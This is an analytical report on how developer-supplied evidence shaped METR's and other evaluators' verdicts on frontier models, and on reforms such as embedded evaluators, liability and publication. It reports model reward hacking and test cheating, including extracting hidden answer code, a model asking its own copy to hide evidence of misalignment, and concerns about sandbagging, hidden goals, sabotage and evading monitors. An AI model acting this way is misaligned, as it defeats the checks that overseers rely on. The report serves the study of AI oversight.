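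Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the task of showing that a system is safe leads people to look for evidence that it is, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo the main problems Haddon-Cave found. Reviewers may also pick up the bias. In a 2014 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae reported Leveson as suggesting that regulators come to share the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they should be challenging it.

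Leveson's critics and supporters usually compare safety cases with a regime in which the regulator prescribes specific precautions and checks that the company has taken them. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), restated her claim as saying that, under safety cases, people are more likely than under prescriptive regulation to conclude wrongly that a system is acceptably safe. Prescribed precautions would also limit the company's freedom to choose what to measure, though they may not suit a technology that changes faster than the rules.

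Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod accident shows what happens when people prepare them badly. The inquiry's findings support this reply. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces passages in which the inquiry found that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. One accident also cannot show how often safety cases fail, because nobody holds inquiries into safe flights.

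On the mailing list, Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft do not suffer from confirmation bias if it is such a serious problem. In the later thread, someone with experience of assessors replied that they seemed to work the same way under both regimes, and that some companies submitted the same evidence for the same equipment to each. This testimony is informed, but people are poor at noticing this sort of bias in themselves and their colleagues.

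Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as resting on false premises, such as the idea that companies write them only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without this bias. If both are right, a safety case written during development may help engineers find and fix hazards while remaining weak evidence for an outsider deciding whether to believe it.

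That outsider still has to decide how much confidence the argument warrants. Researchers have proposed ways to calculate this, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Their proponents usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment. An evaluator whose confidence rises from 90% to 97% after reading a safety case therefore has no proven method for checking whether the document justified the increase.

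## How company documents have moved AI evaluators' conclusions

METR's published verdicts can partly substitute for such a method, because METR usually lists what it measured itself and what the company gave it. Some verdicts are about what a model can do, and others are reviews of Anthropic's reports arguing that the risk from its models is low.

### Verdicts on what a model can do

In a capability verdict, a low estimate is the favourable one, since a weaker model can do less harm.

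| Model | METR's own evidence | The company's material | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Capability tests and an automated review of the model's reasoning | Answers to an assurance checklist | More confidence that the results were not misleading |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 38 hard software tasks and one open-ended research task | A small amount of evidence about capabilities | Supported the view that the model was on trend |
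| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Software tasks, with estimates from 11.3 to over 270 hours | Benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and incident reports | Supported the view that the model was not far ahead of others |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | A few tasks in ten business days | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Formed the main basis of the assessment |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (September 2026) | A few tasks, mainly one in AI research | A questionnaire and an interview | Supported a higher estimate |

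A model's test results can mislead an evaluator if the developer trained the model in a way that hides an ability, or has a better way of running it that the evaluator hasn't seen. METR therefore drew up an assurance checklist, a set of assumptions that it asks the developer to confirm or deny. METR reports that OpenAI's answers about GPT-5 increased its confidence in both its capability measurements and its monitoring of the model. Separately, an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

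METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) prints a similar checklist that METR sent to Anthropic. It includes the assumptions that METR's access is good enough to get roughly the best performance anyone inside the company has seen, and that the developer did not penalise the model for openly reasoning about deception, which could teach it to hide such reasoning. The list also asks the developer to confirm that it has withheld nothing researchers would consider essential for putting an upper limit on dangerous autonomous capabilities. In Milgrom's model, the buyer must be able to verify a similar statement before silence becomes informative. METR cannot verify the developer's statement directly, but it asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers so that those who knew the facts could spot a false one.

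An evaluator should learn more from a checklist than from documents the company chooses. The evaluator picks the questions and can see when the company refuses to answer. A company that answers falsely is lying, whereas it might have left the same information out of its documents unnoticed. But METR presumably expected the company to confirm most of the assumptions. How much a yes should raise METR's confidence depends on how often a company with a problem would know about it and admit it.

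METR's tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. The model generally beat an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on the 38 tasks and solved some that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations. It still sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success in the open-ended research task. METR thought the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, and Anthropic's additional evidence supported that reading. METR concluded that Mythos 5 could probably not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

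Because the test set no upper limit, its result was also consistent with a model far above the trend. METR had to rule that out using the mistakes it had seen, the past trend and what Anthropic told it. METR's summary does not describe Anthropic's evidence, so readers cannot judge how much the conclusion depended on it.

The case of GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to follow, because METR published the numbers. It tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR gives three estimates:

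| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, so a factor of 24 amounts to more than two and a half years of progress. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

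The long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared settled the matter. They led METR to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The trend alone could not have supported this conclusion, since the worry was that a new model might have broken it, so METR also needed OpenAI's scores. OpenAI has a commercial reason not to understate those scores, because it sells models partly on them. In that respect, capability data are safer evidence than a company's account of its own safeguards.

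OpenAI also told METR about misbehaviour by the model inside the company. In one kind of incident, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR added that it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer flaws, since those models might have learned to evade detection.

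This reasoning is coherent, because if visible flaws are evidence that monitoring works, their absence must be some evidence that it doesn't. It also rewards developers for disclosing incidents, which evaluators want to encourage. But a company whose monitoring caught only the clumsiest misbehaviour would have had much the same incidents to report. METR accepts that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot check whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

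In September, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 primarily from Anthropic's information and from background knowledge about trends and earlier models. The questionnaire covered the model's capabilities and "control factors", and METR also interviewed a member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI's contribution to research. METR ran its own tests "to complement" these sources. Twelve weeks earlier, it had assessed Mythos 5 primarily from its own tests and used the company's information to complement them. The growing difficulty of measurement that Kinniment and colleagues describe probably explains much of the change.

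A company has less room to pick favourable results with 212 scores than with five, though it could still leave out unfavourable ones. Anthropic described METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment that the risk was low. Their agreement is weaker evidence of low risk when both worked mainly from the same data.

Company material made the next verdict less favourable. METR believed that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 but released with heavier safeguards, on tasks whose results can be checked. It based this primarily on strong performance in a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic had said in the questionnaire and an interview. This information made the model look more dangerous as well as more impressive, though Anthropic may not have minded, since a more capable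 model is also a better product.

### From broad agreement to "not adequately supported"

In its risk reports, Anthropic openly argues that risk is low, so METR's reviews of them test how METR responds to a company's stated conclusion. In the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as the model planting hidden flaws in code or poisoning the training data of its successors. METR agreed that the risk was low.

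METR had its own estimates of the models' time horizons but relied mostly on Anthropic's evidence, which included unredacted drafts, an internal review, sample data and written answers. It used information omitted from the public version when it agreed that the conclusion extended to Opus 4.1. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's figures comparing the effective computing power that went into different models.

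In its checklist answers for this review, Anthropic first said that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may have been an honest mistake, but METR would have relied on it if it had not asked for details. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed only one and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

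METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might have learned to pursue misaligned goals almost by instinct, without writing about them in its chain of thought, and that the report's tests might not reveal this. METR thought this was unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities, so the objection only slightly reduced METR's confidence.

METR and Anthropic revised their texts in response to each other. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some issues in the final version were new, so these figures do not show how many Anthropic fixed. The public got a better report, but METR was then grading a document it had helped to improve. In March and May 2026, METR instead recommended that readers use its review of each original report rather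 than its review of the revision.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, is harsher in its details than the 2025 review. It covers Claude Opus 4.6 and uses almost the same grading system, so readers can count and compare the grades in each.

| | Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Opus 4.6 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims graded | 16 | 15 |
| Significant issue with the reasoning | 3 | 8 |
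| Significant issue with the information provided | 3 | 0 |
| METR agreed | 14 | 9 |
| METR mostly agreed | 2 | 5 |
| METR was uncertain | 0 | 1 |

METR graded Anthropic's information as better in March than in October but found more weaknesses in the reasoning. Part of the difference comes from a change in method, because METR graded a revised report in October and an original one in March. METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

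METR had two major objections. Anthropic relied on artificial test scenarios without examining in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. It also gave very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, apart from a small staff survey that METR did not expect to reliably catch worrying new abilities.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR marked many of the places where the answers changed its mind. They did not all push the same way:

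- METR had a significant concern about whether training rewarded power-seeking. Anthropic described its scan of the training environments in more detail and explained that people had looked at the 4% where the scan had failed. METR reduced the issue to a minor one.
- Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to share its good record. Private details about the changes in scale and training, together with METR's own uncertain measurements, persuaded METR that the two differed too much for strong assurance.
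- Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in a test of whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said that the model's true score was probably lower. METR worried slightly less about that ability, but thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report contained undiscovered errors.

A single disclosure can reassure an evaluator about the model but weaken its trust in the document, as the last example shows. METR judged that the redacted passages did not greatly affect its conclusions.

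Overall, METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of ability. This uneventful period is fair evidence about what the model can do, because many users would have noticed and publicised a leap. It is weaker evidence about patient sabotage, which by design would produce no incident in the first few weeks. Anthropic also did not have this evidence when it decided to release the model, so an equally careful reviewer would have been less sure then, when a warning could have mattered most.

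In May, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's case, on the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the evidence in the original report alone. It agreed because its own evaluations and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field had since indicated that the model could not do so.

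The weakness was again the staff survey, which covered 16 people. METR criticised its sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. Even if none of 16 randomly chosen employees thinks a model can do a certain job, as many as 17% of all employees could think so, at the 95% confidence level. People are also poor judges of how AI affects their own work. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation of research and had overlooked the danger of AI greatly accelerating research without taking it over.

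In its updated review, METR took account of the corrections it expected Anthropic to make and still found the report's support inadequate. This is the clearest case in the series of a document failing to persuade. METR accepted the report's conclusion that risk was low, but not because of the report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered more ground and described its own limitations at greater length. Its section on misalignment acknowledged, for example, that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believed, or might recognise tests more often. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed that section in October using only the internal version of the report, and called the exercise relatively lightweight. In a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised their verdict as METR questioning the methodology but affirming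 that the risk was low. A review based only on a report can find gaps in an argument and contradictions between its parts, but it is poorly suited to finding a wrong number, such as the mistaken answer about training pressure, which was discovered only because METR could ask for more information.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In November, METR had much better access when it reviewed the August report's section on automated research. It had read the private version and received extensive non-public data for a wider assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

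In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains the test for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's scaling policy. The test is met if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

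According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

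The public sentence was literally true of the central estimate and of the indicator, but it was also true of a factor of 1.2, and readers could not tell which was meant. Anthropic had reduced an uncertain number to a yes-or-no answer, which leaves out nearly all the important information when the number is close to the threshold. The prosecutor's investigation in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model similarly produces honest results with no more detail than the verdict requires. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose the wording to influence a verdict. The test in its policy is whether progress has doubled, so it was natural to answer in those terms.

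How much the missing detail mattered depends on the error in the estimate. If a figure of 1.97 is typically off by about 20% in either direction, the chance that the true factor was above 2 is about 47%. If Anthropic was right that its estimate ran high, and it was 10% too high, the chance is still about 29%. The real uncertainty was probably larger, since Brinsa reports that METR's benchmark-based estimates for October ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on one assumption about task difficulty.

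So Anthropic and METR could agree on every number, yet Anthropic could believe it had probably not crossed the threshold while METR believed it plausibly had. They would differ about how likely a crossing must be before a company should announce one. Under the clearance rule, anyone who considers a missed crossing three times as bad as a premature announcement should treat the threshold as crossed once the probability reaches 25%. There is a good case for reading a threshold that way if it is meant as an early warning. Anthropic could answer that its policy sets the threshold at a factor of 2, not at a 25% chance of a factor of 2.

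The dispute soon became less important. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the project and had not seen the unredacted text, concluded in early November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra also quotes Anthropic telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The models had improved since July, so this does not settle who was right then.

### Did the documents inform METR or win it over?

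The pattern in METR's reviews gives some reason for suspicion. With Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's own tests failed to rule out a dangerous level of ability, and each developer's material helped METR reach a more reassuring conclusion. With GPT-5, the company's answers made a reassuring result more credible. Every overall conclusion METR drew about risk in these reviews was favourable, including the one about a report whose evidence it found inadequate. An evaluator that depends on developers for access might find this comfortable, because it can criticise a company's argument severely without disputing the conclusion.

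METR's way of correcting its drafts could also bias them in Anthropic's favor, because Anthropic had reason to rebut mistaken criticism but not mistaken praise. METR discloses which criticisms it withdrew or softened after receiving private answers, but its public report omits most of the facts behind those changes.

But company documents sometimes made METR more concerned, so they didn't merely reassure. Anthropic's further answers undermined the claim of negligible training pressure, weakened the comparison between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, and raised METR's estimate of Mythos 5.2. The private figures in the August report made it look plausible that a threshold had been crossed, which the public sentence had not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before its investigation at Anthropic.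 If so, the most generous access in the series produced the most alarming findings. That account is secondhand, however, and outsiders can't fully check the findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

Much of the unfavourable shift in METR's conclusions came from its follow-up questions and from figures that Anthropic had left out of its public text. The questions also resolved some criticisms. They mattered because METR, not the company, chose them. This evidence suggests that a document informs an evaluator most when the evaluator can follow up with questions, which is not possible in a review from the document alone, like the one in October 2026.

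The test for a permissive shift cannot show whether METR became more accurate in this case, because nobody knows whether any of these models was unsafe. If all of them were safe enough, a perfect evaluator would have reached the same overall conclusions as one that approved everything.

The companies also chose to take part. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only developers in this series, and the only risk reports METR reviewed in it are Anthropic's. A developer with a weaker case could have declined, and its absence would make documentation look more trustworthy than it is across the industry.

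Comparisons within the series are also difficult because the models and the questions changed along with the access. In 2025, METR could discount its main objection partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. That reason applied less to Opus 4.6 and still less to the models of July 2026, so METR's criticism would probably have sharpened even if Anthropic had sent the same kind of documents each time. The March and May reviews concern the same model but different dangers, sabotage in one and automated research in the other.

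The May review comes closest to a controlled comparison, since METR kept the model and the question fixed and stated what it would have concluded from the report alone. But METR made this hypothetical judgment after seeing the evidence that reassured it.

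## Changes to access, liability and publication that could make verdicts more accurate

Reforms of outside evaluation can change the evaluator's evidence, the blame it faces, or how easily others can check its work. The threshold model allows a rough comparison of the first two. The comparison starts with the strict evaluator, for whom a false clearance is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and assumes that its evidence is weak. It also assumes that 90% of systems are safe and that a false clearance harms society 3 times as much as a false alarm. The last column adds up the harm to society, counting each false alarm as 1.

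| Change | Blame ratio | d′ | Safe systems cleared | Unsafe systems cleared | Harm per 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1 | 38% | 10% | 580 |
| Liability doubles the blame for false clearances | 40 | 1 | 16% | 2% | 760 |
| Legal protection halves it | 10 | 1 | 65% | 27% | 390 |
| Scoring matches blame to society's ratio | 3 | 1 | 95% | 73% | 270 |
| Better access | 20 | 2 | 73% | 8% | 270 |
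| Better access and scoring | 3 | 2 | 94% | 33% | 150 |

Better access and scoring reduce harm by about the same amount, but scoring lets most unsafe systems through and is barely better than clearing everything (300). The ranking also depends on how much worse a false clearance is for society than a false alarm, which nobody has settled. If a false clearance were 20 times as bad, better access would still cut the harm by about 45%, while halving the blame would increase it by 14%. Better access is the safer choice because it reduces harm in both cases.

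### Working inside the developer

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage inside the company long before release, for instance by trying to corrupt its successor. Much of the risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

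On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave them hardware and a place to work, and has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

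A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for three of them, and Transluce published its own:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks), including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within the agreed access, it sets its own priorities.
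- Apollo Research will assess four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developer's control. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
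- Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internal activity, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

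The attestation rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, but it could also make the published record too reassuring. Suppose Apollo hears equal numbers of reassuring and worrying facts, and OpenAI attests to 95% of the reassuring ones and 50% of the worrying ones. If Apollo can independently establish 30% of the facts OpenAI won't attest to, it can publish about 97% of the reassuring facts and 65% of the worrying ones. Apollo's right to disclose refusals is valuable because 91% of the refusals in this example concern worrying facts. A reader who learns of a refusal can therefore make the same sceptical inference as Milgrom's buyer does when a salesman stays silent. The inference is weaker if OpenAI often refuses for other reasons, such as to protect trade secrets.

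Transluce has a stricter limit on what it can publish. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will test at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but may not publish results about such models, which are the ones that could cause the early, internal harm Apollo describes. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. However, Transluce takes no payment, and it will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This record helps readers tell whether an evaluator withheld a firm conclusion because it lacked access or because it was afraid to give one.

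Critics object that the agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well deter an employee with something damaging to report.

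OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but argues that they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. The critics are right about the pledge, since Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Whether the access is good enough depends on what the evaluator is trying to find out. METR can study a training run without reading Slack, but an evaluator needs to hear freely from staff to learn whether they have noticed a problem that management has not disclosed.

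Better evidence would lead strict evaluators to clear more safe systems and lenient ones to clear fewer unsafe systems. The best support for this comes from credit rating, where upgrades and downgrades became more informative after a new rule let agencies keep their access to private information while most outsiders lost theirs. METR's work inside Anthropic also uncovered weaknesses that tests through an API would have missed, but nobody yet knows whether embedded evaluators reach more accurate verdicts.

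Access may also increase blame, because an evaluator who worked inside the company cannot plead ignorance after an accident. Suppose better access raises d′ from 1 to 2 but doubles the strict evaluator's blame ratio to 40. The evaluator then clears 60% of safe systems and 4% of unsafe ones, compared with 38% and 10% originally. Both rates improve, though the evaluator would clear more safe systems without the extra blame.

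### When the evaluator sees more and the public does not

In its first major investigation with this kind of access, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

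Readers can check only part of this. The main public evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that the interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR also considered other ways of analysing the same scores. Most of these fit about equally well, and some implied almost no acceleration. The public data alone are therefore a weak basis for choosing a factor of 2 over a much smaller one.

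METR also based its conclusions about risk on private evidence, and it reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. By Mowshowitz's reading, one of METR's central conclusions is that it saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. Readers have to take that conclusion on trust because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers must trust its judgment as well as its honesty.

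METR's access was also limited. It studied internal data and interviewed staff but, as Brinsa notes, did not ask to run the unreleased models itself. Partway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about that division. METR could at least tell readers about the withdrawn check, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and had their work reviewed by a colleague without that conflict.

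Fuller access can therefore help the evaluator tell safe models from dangerous ones without helping the public do so. It also does little to correct an evaluator that depends on the developer. Such an evaluator may clear every model, however good its evidence, if its false clearances are seldom discovered. Access does not make their discovery more likely if the developer redacts the evidence that outsiders would need. METR's alarming conclusion suggests that it was not clearing models regardless of the evidence. But METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access, so its complaints about secrecy may understate its concerns.

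Redactions had mattered much less in the four-company pilot that spring, when METR reported few that were important to its conclusions. This may be because the pilot examined the behaviour of companies' agents, which is less of a trade secret than the pace of their research. If so, evaluators will be able to publish less of their evidence as they look more deeply into how companies build their models.

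### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

Six weeks before the acceleration assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should produce and publish evidence instead of concentrating on verifying companies' claims. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too imprecise to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Evaluators should therefore work more like scientists, who form hypotheses, look for many kinds of evidence, and show readers what they found. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could make the difficult scientific judgments themselves.

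Cotra expects publication to help in three ways. Companies could learn in detail what their competitors do and test whether it works on their own systems. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from rapid progress, could help set safety standards. And everyone could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

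A bare verdict leaves out much that readers need. In its May review of Anthropic's case on automated research, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and a bare verdict would have conveyed only the agreement. Publishing more than the verdict should also make evaluators more accurate by changing what they are blamed for. Readers who can see that the evidence pointed to low risk have less reason to condemn an unlucky clearance, so a defensive evaluator can be less strict. A lenient evaluator has to be stricter if readers can see when a clearance went beyond the evidence. The nearest test of this second effect is the unannounced back-checks in Gujarat, though they were only one part of the package that reduced false reports there. Nobody has tested either effect on AI evaluators.

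Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that evaluators lack the time to publish everything and must protect intellectual property. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on methods, but not the prompts or code.

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone can't justify trust in frontier developers, because many important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They point to other industries in which independent auditors review sensitive information and publish only their conclusions. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that other information, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

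Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, defended the November redactions. Brinsa reports his argument that the details could show other laboratories how to speed up, though he conceded that removing them made METR's work harder to check. The argument has force, because if AI is accelerating AI research dangerously fast, publishing instructions for doing it is a bad idea. But Anthropic would want to keep the same details from competitors even if publishing them were harmless, and an outsider cannot tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the company. METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them.

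Cotra's and McCandlish's arguments apply best to different kinds of evidence, so they disagree less than they seem to. Cotra wants competitors to copy effective monitoring and safety training, which would usually reduce risk. McCandlish fears that they will copy ways of speeding up research, which could increase risk. Companies therefore have a stronger case for redacting how they speed up research than for redacting how often their monitors miss misbehaviour. Evidence about missed misbehaviour still needs care, since a detailed list of what a monitor misses would help someone trying to evade it.

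When evidence has to stay secret, people other than the evaluator and the company's managers can still check it. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes about access and redactions to that committee. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full audit reports to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the writer Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A committee linked to the developer is less independent than a regulator or Congress, but any of them could notice a verdict that went beyond its evidence. A second evaluator could too, if the developer let it read the first evaluator's file under the same secrecy rules.

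### Legal protection, liability and scoring

Brundage and colleagues propose "targeted safe harbors", legal protections for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith. Auditors would have to follow established best practices to qualify, and the protections should not create cases where nobody is liable for harm.

Whether legal protection makes an evaluator stricter or more lenient depends on whose lawsuits it blocks. If people harmed by a system could not sue the evaluator that cleared it, the evaluator would risk less by wrongly clearing systems and would become more lenient. American auditors gave fewer warnings before bankruptcies after Congress restricted securities lawsuits in 1995, apparently in response. In military medicine, immunity from lawsuits reduced hospital spending by about 5% without visible harm to patients, which suggests that some of the caution it removed was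 wasteful.

Protection against the developer has the opposite effect. If a company could not sue over a critical report, or cut off access because of one, the evaluator would risk less by giving an unfavourable verdict and would become stricter. AI evaluators probably need this protection more at present than protection against lawsuits by the public. METR has acknowledged that its working relationships with developers affected its judgment, whereas no one has shown that fear of public lawsuits has changed an AI evaluator's verdict.

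Others may prefer to make evaluators liable when they negligently clear a system. A negligence rule punishes only careless work, so in principle an evaluator can protect itself by investigating properly. The Dodd-Frank Act came close to applying such a rule to credit raters, who appear to have responded by issuing lower ratings that were less informative to investors. But ratings became both stricter and more accurate after Enron's collapse, which suggests that pressure can improve accuracy when raters have obvious improvements to make.

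AI evaluators have less room to improve on their own because the developer controls most of the evidence. An evaluator that is liable for what it misses but cannot demand the data can protect itself only by refusing, abstaining or leaving the field. Donors fund some evaluators and may not want to pay for lawsuits over developers' products. Liability would be less likely to produce defensive verdicts if it covered only what the evaluator could have found with the access it had, and if developers were liable for evidence they withheld.

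Scoring evaluators on both kinds of error avoids the one-sidedness of lawsuits. The evaluator would have to state probabilities, which others could grade with a rule such as the Brier score, originally devised for weather forecasts. If p is the stated probability of an event and o is 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the penalty is

(p − o)²

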